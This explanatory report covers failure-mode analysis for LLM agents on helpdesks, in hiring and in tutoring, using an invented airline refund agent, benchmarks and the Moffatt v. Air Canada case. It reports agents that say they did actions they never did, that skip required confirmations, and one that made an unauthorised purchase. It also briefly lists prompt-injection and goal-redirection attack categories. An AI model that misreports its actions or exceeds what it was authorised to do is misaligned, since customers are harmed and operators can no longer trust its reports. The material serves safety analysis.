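# Failure-mode analysis for LLM agents in helpdesks, hiring and tutoring

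## What a triage agent does, and what counts as a failure

In failure-mode analysis, a safety engineering method, analysts list the ways a system can go wrong, work out how each would affect people, and choose measures against them. A triage agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM) that decides whether to answer a person's request, act on it, refuse it or pass it to a human. Companies run such agents on their helpdesks, employers use them to sort job applications, and schools use them as tutors. The affected person, meaning the person an error harms, may never have interacted with the agent.

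Triage is a hospital term for sorting patients by urgency, and agents sort cases differently in each setting. A helpdesk agent answers a question, issues a refund or escalates, which means passing the conversation to a human who can resolve it. A hiring agent compares an application with the criteria for the job and advances it to interview, holds it for a recruiter or rejects it. At nearly every message, a tutoring agent chooses whether to give a hint, explain the step in full, or alert a teacher because the pupil is stuck or in distress. A wrong rejection is harder to correct than a poor hint, because a tutoring agent can fix the hint in its next message, while a rejected applicant usually has no further exchange with the hiring agent.

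OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the term more narrowly, for a first point of contact that routes customers to separate agents for technical support, sales or orders. It makes sense to analyse the whole chain as one agent, because the customer sees one chat either way and a routing mistake can do as much harm as a later one.

### One request, from message to refund

Suppose an airline's refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and issues 5,000 refunds. In each conversation, the airline checks the one reply that tells the customer what she is entitled to, so it checks 100,000 replies a month. The airline and all its figures are invented, but its design follows the simulated airline in *τ²-Bench* (2025), by Barres, Dong and colleagues. That test bed has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its agent has six tools that read records and six that change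 them.

A customer writes that she cannot make her flight on Tuesday and wants her money back. The LLM receives her message along with the operator's instructions, which set out the agent's role and limits. These instructions are based on a written policy. Under the airline policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), the agent must obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. The policy also includes optional travel insurance, at 30 dollars per passenger, which makes a full refund possible. The agent may cancel only whole trips that the customer has not yet flown.

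A short policy fits in the agent's instructions, but a long one is kept in a document store. A search step called retrieval then finds passages that seem to match the request and adds them to the model's input. The bank agent in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) uses a knowledge base this way. Because the model bases its answer on the retrieved passages, it can give outdated information from a withdrawn page that nobody deleted.

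Next the agent calls a tool, a function in the airline's software that the model triggers by writing the function's name and the values it needs. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists an airline agent's tools. One, `get_reservation_details`, only reads a record. Two others, `cancel_reservation` and `send_certificate`, are state-changing actions because they alter a record or give out something of value. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, distinguishes a tool from a task such as identity verification, which combines several tool calls. An agent's calls can all run without an error even if it never verifies who is writing. Skipping a required step like this is a procedural violation, even if the outcome is right.

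In a confirmation step, the agent in *τ-Emotion-Bench* must list the details of the action and get an explicit yes before it alters a booking. An agent also needs a memory, often just the conversation so far, which the software feeds back to the model at each step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents may lose earlier instructions or drift from their role as this record grows.

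If the agent cannot resolve the matter, it can hand over to a human. This is also a tool call, and the operator writes the rules for it. The bank agent in *τ-Knowledge* must ask before it transfers anyone. If the agent could handle the matter itself, the customer must ask for a human four times before it may transfer them, unless the knowledge base contains a different rule.

OpenAI describes the sequence as a loop in which the model runs repeatedly until it replies without a tool call, meets an error or reaches a maximum number of turns. The customer's single message about Tuesday may therefore take several passes through the model. The results end up in both the conversation and the airline's records, a feature of customer service that *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) also stresses, and the two can disagree. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found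 that GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer had agreed to it and then never made the tool call. A customer in that position leaves the chat believing a refund is on the way.

Testing the LLM alone therefore does not test the agent. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on customer records, scores the complete system because the same model can behave differently with other tools or routing.

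### Why the same request can get two answers

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model then uses the text so far, including that token, to compute the next set of probabilities. Suppose that, after the question about Tuesday, "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "Unfortunately" 0.2 (invented figures). About one customer in five would get a reply that opens like a refusal, and the rest of the reply tends to follow from its opening.

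A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Output can still vary at zero because computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, and server load can affect that order. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. The customer-service tasks came from *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. Another LLM plays the customer in those tasks, so some of the variation may come from the simulated customer.

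Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on one task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A refund agent that gets a case right in four runs out of five is 80% accurate on that case but scores only 0.36 for consistency. They also rephrased each task in five ways without changing its meaning, and how much this lowered success varied a lot between models.

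Their newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger ones have appeared since. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on customer-service cases with written policies and simulated customers. Gemini 3.8 came first with 94.15 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best average over five kinds of task, scored 85.81 on these cases, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.71. The researchers wrote the cases as tests, so the scores can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary traffic, but they suggest that the strongest general model is not necessarily the best one for a helpdesk.

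### Failure mode, hazard, harm and control

A failure mode is a specific way the agent, or the process around it, does not do what it should. Reid and colleagues associate failure modes with the question of what could happen, and reserve "risk" for a failure mode together with its probability and the severity of its consequences. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. Harm is an identifiable person's loss of money, opportunity, privacy, learning, safety or time. A control is any measure that prevents a failure, detects it or repairs its effects.

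Definitions of "hazard" vary. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on hazard analysis, defines it as a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adapts a military standard's definition: a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. For a triage agent, it is more useful to define a hazard as a state, because a false sentence can remain in a customer's chat for days, during which someone can find and correct it.

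One event at the invented airline shows the terms apart. The customer holds a ticket that she cannot return for money.

| Step | What happens | Term | A control that could act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The search returns a refund page that the airline withdrew a year ago | Failure mode | Staff delete withdrawn pages from the store |
| Stated | The agent tells her she can have her money back until the day before departure | Hazard: a false rule now stands in her chat | A check compares the reply with the current policy before she sees it |
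| Relied on | She buys a second ticket, for $400, on another day | The hazard meets a person who acts on it | The airline sends a correction while she can still change her plans |
| Paid for | The refund desk rejects her claim | Harm: she is $400 out of pocket | The airline repays her |

The model's reply accurately reflected the retrieved page, so a test comparing the two would pass it. The fault lies in the document store, which is why the definition of a failure mode has to cover more than the agent. The chain can also stop at any row. Many customers will read the false rule and do nothing. If the airline honours the promise, it bears the $400 loss, but the customer may still have spent an hour on the telephone, and lost time is on the list of harms. If she never claims, neither she nor the airline finds out that anything went wrong, which makes it a silent failure.

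The number of failures can vary widely from row to row. Suppose the withdrawn page turns up in one conversation in 1,000, and one in ten of those customers acts on it (both rates are invented). The airline then makes 100 false statements a month and ten customers suffer a loss, so a manager who counts complaints will see ten at most. An error in one refund out of 1,000 would give only five wrong refunds a month, because the airline handles far fewer refunds than conversations.

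Controls also introduce failures. A false block occurs when a check stops a correct reply, which can leave a customer who is owed money without an answer. Residual risk is the harm still expected with all the controls in place.

### Three hard cases

A pupil pastes an equation into a tutoring agent, and the agent solves it, correctly and with clear reasons. He copies the solution out, and in the test a week later he cannot solve one like it. By the standard of correctness nothing went wrong. Deng and colleagues grade the mathematics in their tutoring tasks on whether the tutor's final solution is right and its reasoning valid, and GPT-6 Astra scores 98.74 out of 100. (They score separately whether the tutor met needs that the student had voiced, but a pupil who wants the answer will hardly voice a need to struggle for it.)

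Whether this was a failure depends on what the agent should have done. If the school's instructions call for a hint first, the agent broke them. If they call only for correct answers, every part of the system did its job, but the pupil still lost his practice. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar loss on Washington State ferries. Rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, so the ferries' motion disabled the cars, and service stopped until tow trucks cleared the decks. No part of any car had failed. In the pupil's case, the failure mode is that the instructions leave out the purpose of tutoring, and the hazard is that someone who has not yet tried the problem sees a full solution. After three honest attempts, the same solution might be just what he needs, so the text of a reply is not enough to determine whether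 the reply was a failure.

In hiring, it can be hard to say whether a failure caused a loss. An agent misreads the dates on a nurse's CV, credits her with two years of experience instead of five, and rejects her. She also lacks a licence that the post requires, so a careful recruiter would have turned her down anyway. The misreading is a failure mode, and the hazard is a screening system that miscounts years for everyone who lays out a CV as she does. Whether she was harmed depends on the baseline, and the natural one is what would have happened if the agent and the process around it had worked properly. By that measure she lost no opportunity, but she may have lost time if the employer gave her the wrong reason and she spends the next year gaining experience instead of getting the licence.

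A weakness of the baseline is that it relies on a decision nobody made, and the employer has an interest in believing she would have been "rejected anyway". That claim is fairly safe where a fixed requirement settles the matter, as the licence does here, but much less safe where a recruiter would have weighed her against other applicants. Either way, the failure mode stays on the list, because the next nurse who uses the same layout may hold the licence.

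Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent that she has to get out of her Tuesday flight. Her insurance covers her reason, so the agent cancels the booking and refunds the fare without asking her to confirm. This is what she wanted and it does no harm, but it is a procedural violation because the airline's policy requires an explicit yes. Cao and colleagues call this a corrupt success. They rechecked airline and retail tasks that GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 had passed, and found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model. That range covers six kinds of check, including checks for false statements about policy and invented data, so it does not measure missing approvals alone. Newer models may do better.

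The cancellation counts as a failure even if the customer's wish was plain and a further question would only have delayed her. The agent acted on an inference from her words, and it could have done the same to a customer who hoped to get out of Tuesday's flight by moving to Wednesday's. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without authorisation, bypassing the user's confirmation. Still, the good service this customer received is a reason not to treat all violations alike. Cao and colleagues concede that their scoring does treat them alike, and they propose weights for operational risk as an improvement. The airline would do best to record the cancellation as a failure that caused no harm and to search its 5,000 refunds for others like it, because a satisfied customer has no reason to report one.

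## How failure modes are listed

The airline can search its refunds for a failure only after someone has imagined it or seen it happen. Before launch, analysts can go through the agent's design part by part or action by action, and borrow from published lists of failures. Once they have conversations, even test ones, they can read them for errors.

### Part by part: FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts divide a system into components. They ask how each could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, and which existing control would prevent or reveal it. They record the answers in the rows of a worksheet. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into car manufacturing in the 1970s. *AI- and Ontology-Based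 Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical row for an electric car window, in which the part holding the motor's carbon brushes gets bent, current intermittently reaches the wrong coils, and the motor turns too slowly and weakly.

Four rows for the refund agent might look like this (all invented):

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control |
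|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | The search returns a withdrawn refund page | Nobody deleted the page when the policy changed | The agent promises money back on a ticket that does not allow it | None |
| Identity check | The agent opens a booking for someone who has no right to it | The reservation tool needs only a reservation number | A stranger reads or cancels the trip | The instructions tell the agent to ask for a user ID |
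| Refund tool | It pays the same refund twice | The tool times out after paying, and the agent calls it again | The airline later reclaims money that the customer may have spent | Finance staff compare payments with bookings once a month |
| Handover | The chat goes to a queue with no staff | The night shift ended, but the transfer tool stayed on | The customer waits while her flight leaves | None |

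The last column needs careful reading because a listed control may be weak. For the identity check, the control is a sentence in the agent's instructions, which the agent might not follow. A reservation tool that rejects any call without a matching user ID would be a much stronger control.

An LLM is hard to enter in the worksheet as a single component. A motor brush can fail in only a handful of ways, but an LLM can produce any text, and a row that reads "gives a wrong answer" doesn't help analysts choose a control. Analysts do better to list each of the model's jobs separately, such as stating the fare rules, asking for identification or reporting what a tool returned.

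Younus and colleagues report that teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective, and speculative when the technology is new and has no history of failures. Both problems apply to a refund agent. They also report that FMEA often misses unexpected interactions between components. This happens because each row starts with one component that fails, so there is no obvious row for the tutoring agent that correctly solved the pupil's equation.

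### Action by action: STPA

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, analysts first list the losses people could suffer and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls whom and what information comes back. For each control action in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller does not take it, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stops it too soon, or continues it too long.

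Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to agents that use tools. They list everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The refund agent's customer values her money and her chance to travel, so the losses include a refund that never comes and a trip cancelled by mistake. The other passengers on her booking may never see the chat, but they value their seats, so losing those seats is also a loss.

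At the invented airline, the managers control the agent, and the agent controls the refund tool, which sends payment orders to the bank. The drawing exposes a gap, because the bank reports failed payments to the finance department only, and the agent therefore cannot know whether a customer's money arrived. The analysts then put the four questions to the action "issue refund":

| Question | Unsafe case | Who is harmed, and how |
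|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent cancels the trip and promises a refund but never calls the refund tool | The customer has neither a flight nor her money |
| Wrongly taken | The agent sends the money to a card that the person in the chat has just supplied, and that person did not pay for the ticket | The real buyer loses the fare |
| Wrong time or order | The refund goes out three weeks after the cancellation | The customer cannot afford another flight in time |
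| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent refunds two of the three passengers, or repeats a payment after a timeout | The third passenger is out of pocket, or the airline pays twice |

The last question applies here only because the refund can involve several payments; a single payment cannot stop too soon. When a question has no sensible answer, the analysts record why.

Analysts turn each unsafe case into a constraint on the design. For the case where the agent never calls the tool, they might require that it not announce a refund until the tool has returned a payment reference. They then look for ways the agent could break this rule. Suppose the tool returns "request accepted" as soon as it queues a payment, and the model interprets this as confirmation that the money has been sent. The customer gets a false assurance even though the tool worked as specified and the model's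 interpretation was a natural one.

Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. The harm comes from combining a tool that reads private details with one that sends messages, even though nobody attacks the system and every tool works. A refund agent that notifies everyone on a booking could similarly expose a passenger's medical reason for cancelling.

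STPA takes a lot of work. Asking the four questions about each of twelve tools produces 48 cells for the refund agent alone. The cells also cover only what is in the drawing, so they will leave out the other passengers if nobody drew them.

### Published taxonomies

Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents in April 2025. Its red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, listed the failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, refined the list with other groups in the company, and then interviewed outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an intruder changing what the agent is trying to do, from safety failures, such as unequal service to different users. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones, such as bias and false statements, that matter more in agents.

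In June 2026 the company added seven categories. A year of red-team work on deployed systems had confirmed some of the original predictions and falsified others, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. The new categories are:

- plugins and other components from outside suppliers that carry hostile instructions
- instructions that redirect the agent's goal while appearing to serve its task
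- an agent that claims permissions it does not have when it deals with another agent
- visual tricks against agents that operate a screen
- material planted early in a session to bias later steps
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's tools, instructions or approval rules.

All seven additions are attacks or make attacks easier. A company whose agent pays out money needs such a list, and few customer-service managers would think of a medical certificate with hidden instructions to the agent. But the withdrawn page, the double payment and the unstaffed queue in the worksheet can all happen without an attacker. An airline that works only from the additions would also miss failures covered in the safety part of the 2025 taxonomy, such as false statements and unequal service.

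MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, worked with expert annotators to identify them in 150 traces, or step-by-step records, of ordinary runs. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some modes are faults in the system's design, such as losing the conversation history. Others arise between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The rest concern checking, such as stopping too early or verifying a result incorrectly.

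Parts of MAST suit a refund agent well. "Fail to ask for clarification" describes the agent that cancelled a booking when the customer said they had to get out of Tuesday's flight. The modes for failures between agents matter less in this setting. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to runs on *τ²-Bench* and found these modes less prominent than on coding tasks. The researchers labelled only failed runs, so they would not have examined corrupt successes of the kind that Cao and colleagues found. The modes in a taxonomy also depend on the systems studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that keep their data private from one another. Some of its modes have no counterpart in MAST, and three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not arise there.

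Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that Microsoft sorts failures by their effect on safe operation, and that MAST covers coordination among agents, not with people. They sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 modes that describe what went wrong between the agent and a person. Two of these are a failed handover to a human and a harm that the person cannot get repaired. In one incident, the support agent of Cursor, a programming software company, told customers under the name "Sam" that a login fault was company policy. No such policy existed, but customers took the reply as official, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. This taxonomy comes closest to a helpdesk's needs, but it mostly leaves out silent failures because an incident becomes public only if someone notices it.

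### Reading transcripts

The airline can also build a list from its own conversations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a reader follows each case from the request to its final state, takes free notes, and marks the earliest error that led to the others. The reader then groups the notes into roughly five to ten themes. In the case of the customer who lost $400, the earliest error was the withdrawn page in the document store. If the reader marks the most visible error instead, the note will say "false statement about refunds", and someone will rewrite the agent's instructions, which would not remove the page.

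Social scientists call the free labelling open coding and the grouping axial coding. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes axial coding as a search for what existing labels have in common. In refund transcripts, the labels "promised a refund, made no call", "said it was done after an error message" and "gave a reference number that does not exist" could form the category "reported an action it did not take".

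Knowing when to stop reading transcripts is hard. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of silent failures in code-repair agents, treated the labelling as complete when two batches of 50 traces in a row produced no new label. This rule can easily miss rare failures. At the invented airline, the withdrawn page turns up in one conversation in 1,000, so the chance that 100 random transcripts don't include it is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. The airline would have to read about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. It should also sample refunds separately, because 200 random conversations would include only about ten refund cases.

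People who read transcripts sometimes disagree about whether the agent failed. In the code-repair study, two raters agreed on 28 of 35 suspected failures. A transcript also leaves out what happens after the chat, such as a customer buying a second ticket, so the airline should read it together with the tool log, the booking record and any later complaint.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* concedes that there is only thin evidence that this procedure improves an agent. Its author's early taxonomy left out the failure modes that dominated the project's traces, although published taxonomies covered related categories. This suggests checking a home-made list against a published one.

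Each method misses different failures. An FMEA team will find the double payment if someone thinks of timeouts, while the STPA question about continuing too long leads directly to it. Neither the worksheet nor the STPA table above includes hidden instructions in a medical certificate, and transcripts will not show them until someone tries them. Microsoft's taxonomy would prompt an analyst to look for them. Transcripts are best for learning what customers want. If many customers ask the refund agent whether they may fly after surgery, a reader will see this within days, while a team working from the design might never consider it.

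### Using LLMs to draft the analysis

LLMs can take over some of this work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) present a free tool they built to automate several steps of STPA. They tested it on analyses by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy and time savings.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used ordinary code to create a slot for every combination of controller, action and STPA question. The LLM must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, so it cannot skip a question. However, the LLM also drafts the control structure, so it can still leave out a controller or an action.

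In one study, five models analysed an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. At the same settings, Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system and GPT-4o listed 45. Both models are now old. No safety engineers independently scored the results, so the longer list may not be better.

Repeat runs of one model varied less. When the researchers re-ran four of the models with other random seeds, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the mean in 11 of 12 cases. However, runs with similar counts can still differ in content. In another experiment, two models analysed the drafting tool under five sets of instructions, three times each. Under the fullest set, the count barely changed (97 unsafe actions, give or take 2), but the runs agreed less on which themes appeared than under any other set, with a kappa of 0.54. The researchers had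 earlier found a jump in coverage under the fullest instructions, but it disappeared when they repeated the work at fixed settings.

LLMs that read transcripts are also inconsistent. *LOGOS* (2025) compared categories drafted by an LLM with MAST. The LLM's categories omitted two MAST modes, conversation reset and information withholding, but included some that MAST lacks, such as one for authentication errors. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that LLM judges given identical inputs and definitions could disagree about why a run had failed. The airline could reasonably use an LLM to produce candidate failure modes over several runs, as long as someone who knows refunds decides which to keep and what is missing.

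### When a list is complete enough to deploy on

No list of failure modes is exhaustive. To launch the agent, the airline needs only the weaker claim that whatever is missing will do little harm. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. The analysts know what people will use the agent for.
2. For those uses, they have examined the components and the ways in which these affect one another.
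3. Several analysts, working independently, have stopped finding new failure modes, so any that remain are rare or minor.
4. Every listed mode that could do serious harm has a control that works.
5. The expected harm is therefore small enough to launch.

We can test whether the controls work, but the rest of the argument depends on the list of failure modes. The premise about uses is weak because users can type anything into a chat window. Microsoft had to revise its taxonomy partly because agents that operate a screen had moved from research into products, and the original had no category for them. Doshi and colleagues would reply that the airline should keep the agent's task narrow, since precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that does everything. A refund agent that forwards all other requests has fewer unknown uses, but the LLM can still make mistakes about which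 requests to forward.

Interactions between components cast doubt on the next premise. Reid and colleagues warn that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together, and the calendar example shows that the same holds for tools. Twelve tools can form 132 ordered pairs and 1,320 ordered triples, even if no tool repeats. Engineers can check the pairs by hand, but hardly the triples. As a partial solution, Doshi and colleagues wrote a formal model of their tool framework and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks of private data when there were no rules, and none once the rules were in force. This method works for a rule such as "private details never go into an email to outsiders", but nobody has a comparable formal rule for "the customer is not misled".

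Some evidence supports the premise about independent analysts. Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 incidents that belonged in their study, all of which fitted the existing 12 modes. But the sample is small. Even if one missed incident in eight needed a new mode, a sample of 23 would contain none about 5% of the time. The modes are also very broad. One of them, in which an agent goes beyond what the user delegated, covers both an image tool that lightened a student's skin and an agent that bought eggs when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. New incidents fit easily into a mode that broad, but it is little help to an engineer deciding which control to build.

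Analysts who resemble each other are a more serious problem, because their lists can overlap enough to look complete when they aren't. Suppose one analyst lists 30 failure modes and another lists 24, with 20 on both lists (invented figures). The second analyst found two thirds of the first one's modes. If they worked independently, her 24 are probably about two thirds of all the modes, which puts the total at about 36. The two lists together contain 34, so about two are missing. If the analysts share a background, part of the overlap comes from their thinking alike, and many more may be missing.

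LLMs seem prone to this. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), LLMs that appraised research papers on microbes and cancer tended to name the same limitations, while human experts named different, complementary ones. Appraising papers is not hazard analysis, but one of Tetteh and colleagues' comparisons had a similar result. Four models together covered 17 of 21 general safety themes, no more than the most thorough of them covered alone. For the refund agent, a fraud investigator and a refund desk clerk would probably add more to the list than another model would.

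These objections show that the argument doesn't justify deployment in general, but the airline can rely less on the list when it launches. It could require a person's approval before the agent pays out more than $200 (an invented limit), which would restrict the loss from a forged certificate and from failure modes that nobody has thought of. Reading transcripts after launch will reveal some of the missing modes. The payment limit does nothing to prevent false statements, because the agent can make them without using a tool.

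## Tracing a failure to the person harmed, and ranking it

A false statement about refunds costs nobody anything until someone acts on it. To find out who gets hurt and how badly, analysts can fill in the same six links for every failure on their list:

- error: what the agent or the process around it did wrong, and why
- exposure: who received the wrong answer or was subject to the wrong action
- reliance: who acted on it
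- loss: what it cost an identifiable person
- discovery: who noticed, how, and how much later
- remedy: what the operator put right, and for whom.

The person who relies on an error may not be the person harmed by it. When a recruiter relies on a hiring agent's wrong score, for example, the applicant loses the interview. If the agent itself cancels the wrong trip, the loss doesn't depend on anyone relying on the error, so the chain goes directly from exposure to loss. A failure is silent if the entry under discovery is "nobody".

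### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is detailed enough to fill in most of the chain from the failure to the person harmed. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

| Link | What happened |
|---|---|
| Error | The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept applications after travel. |
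| Exposure | Jake Moffatt asked about these fares on 11 November 2022, the day a grandmother died. The decision gives no number of other customers who got the same answer. |
| Reliance | Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 that day, and a flight back for $845.38 five days later. |
| Loss | The tribunal put the difference between these prices and the bereavement fares at $650.88. |
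| Discovery | Moffatt applied on 17 November and later learned from employees that the airline did not allow this. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". |
| Remedy | A year later the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. |

The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt had also called the airline on the first day, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380, but there is no evidence that the employee explained when to apply.

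Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline's other points also failed. It said the correct information was on another page, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. It relied on the terms of its tariff without submitting them. Rivers also inferred that it wanted credit for a $200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

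Rivers found negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, a claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. He added $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees to the damages. (The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, since two of the sums in the decision are each off by $10.)

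The size of the loss depends on the baseline, as it did for the rejected nurse. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so with no answer there might have been no trip. The award instead fits the assumption that a correct answer would have led Moffatt to apply before flying and pay the reduced fare. It does not compensate Moffatt for the time spent on months of emails.

The entry for exposure is nearly empty because the legal test concerns one claimant. The employee who admitted the error wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. An update protects later customers but doesn't help anyone who had already bought a ticket because of the same answer.

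### Whether a firm must look for others

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a beauty clinic whose chatbot had falsely told users that its two managing directors were medical specialists. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had brought the case. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own commercial acts, because the clinic had put it into service and had enough control over what it told people. The court banned the clinic from repeating the claims, under threat of fines of up to €250,000, and ordered it to pay €260 in costs. Each false answer had ended with an offer to book an appointment, so some users may have booked because of what they read. The association did not ask for the clinic to contact these users, and the court did not order it to.

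The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), sees a possible trend in the Canadian and German cases towards strict liability for what a company's chatbot tells people on its own website. Neither case came from a high-level court, and the Hamm court allowed an appeal. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, says it is still an open question in England whether chatbot providers owe users a duty of care.

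These authorities deal with responsibility for a wrong answer. A separate question is whether a company that learns of one wrong answer must look for other people who received it. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq that draws this distinction, even if a chatbot had no authority to bind the company, the circumstances may require the company to investigate, find out whether the error affected other users, and repair the harm.

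Regulators differ in how much they ask of firms. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a firm is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee. The firm should act quickly when something goes wrong, especially if the agent reaches many people or vulnerable people. The CMA suggests refining prompts or workflows and warns that a firm may have to compensate consumers, but it does not tell firms to trace people the agent has already misinformed.

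Australian financial firms have a much more explicit standard, although it was not written for AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) expects them to try to identify everyone who has or may have suffered a loss. ASIC's *Making it right* (2022), a guide to compensating customers, advises firms to search broadly for those affected and to have evidence for leaving anyone out.

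ASIC's standard does not bind airlines, and neither the Canadian tribunal nor the German court had to decide whether the company should have searched. Still, the duty of care in Moffatt's case suggests an argument for searching. A company that knows its agent gave many customers a false rule, and that some may still be about to act on it, can prevent part of the loss by messaging them. It would be hard to call correcting only the source page reasonable care.

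### Why complaints miss most of the people harmed

At the invented airline's rates, the refund page it withdrew a year ago has misinformed 1,200 customers, and 120 of them have lost $400 each. If one in five of those 120 complains (another invented rate), the airline receives 24 complaints in the year, or two a month. A manager who measures errors by counting complaints would put the error rate at one in 50,000 conversations, when the real rate is one in 1,000.

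The other 96 have various reasons not to complain. When the refund desk rejects a claim, the customer may assume she misread the chat. She may no longer have the text, whereas Moffatt had a screenshot, and few people will pursue an airline for 15 months over $650. The Hamm court thought that many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they believe machines are less likely to make mistakes than people. It cited no measurements, but if it is right, many customers will blame themselves before they blame the agent.

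False refusals are even harder to detect. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her insurance does not cover her reason for cancelling, she closes the chat and loses the fare. The log looks much like that of a customer who got a correct answer. Customers also rarely complain about errors in their favour, at least until the airline asks for its money back.

People who never used the agent usually have no reason to complain until the loss affects them, and even then they may not know the agent caused it. If a passenger's companion chats with an agent and it cancels both seats, the passenger may find out at the airport. An answer can also harm the people it describes. DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) reports on two Munich publishers that sued Google over false answers from its AI. The publishers found out and could afford to sue, but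 some people an agent describes wrongly will not find out or will not have the money.

### Finding the others in the records

ASIC's approach to consumer remediation transfers well to chat logs. *New regulatory guidance on consumer remediation*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons, lists the steps in order: securing the records, investigating the cause and extent of the failure, setting the period to review, identifying the people affected, and testing the result.

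If the airline deletes chats on a schedule, it has to preserve the records immediately. If it keeps them for only 30 days, perhaps for good privacy reasons, it can trace only about 100 of the 1,200 customers. For each reply, the log should include the text, the time, the customer's account, the versions of the model and the operator's instructions, the retrieved passages, and any tool calls.

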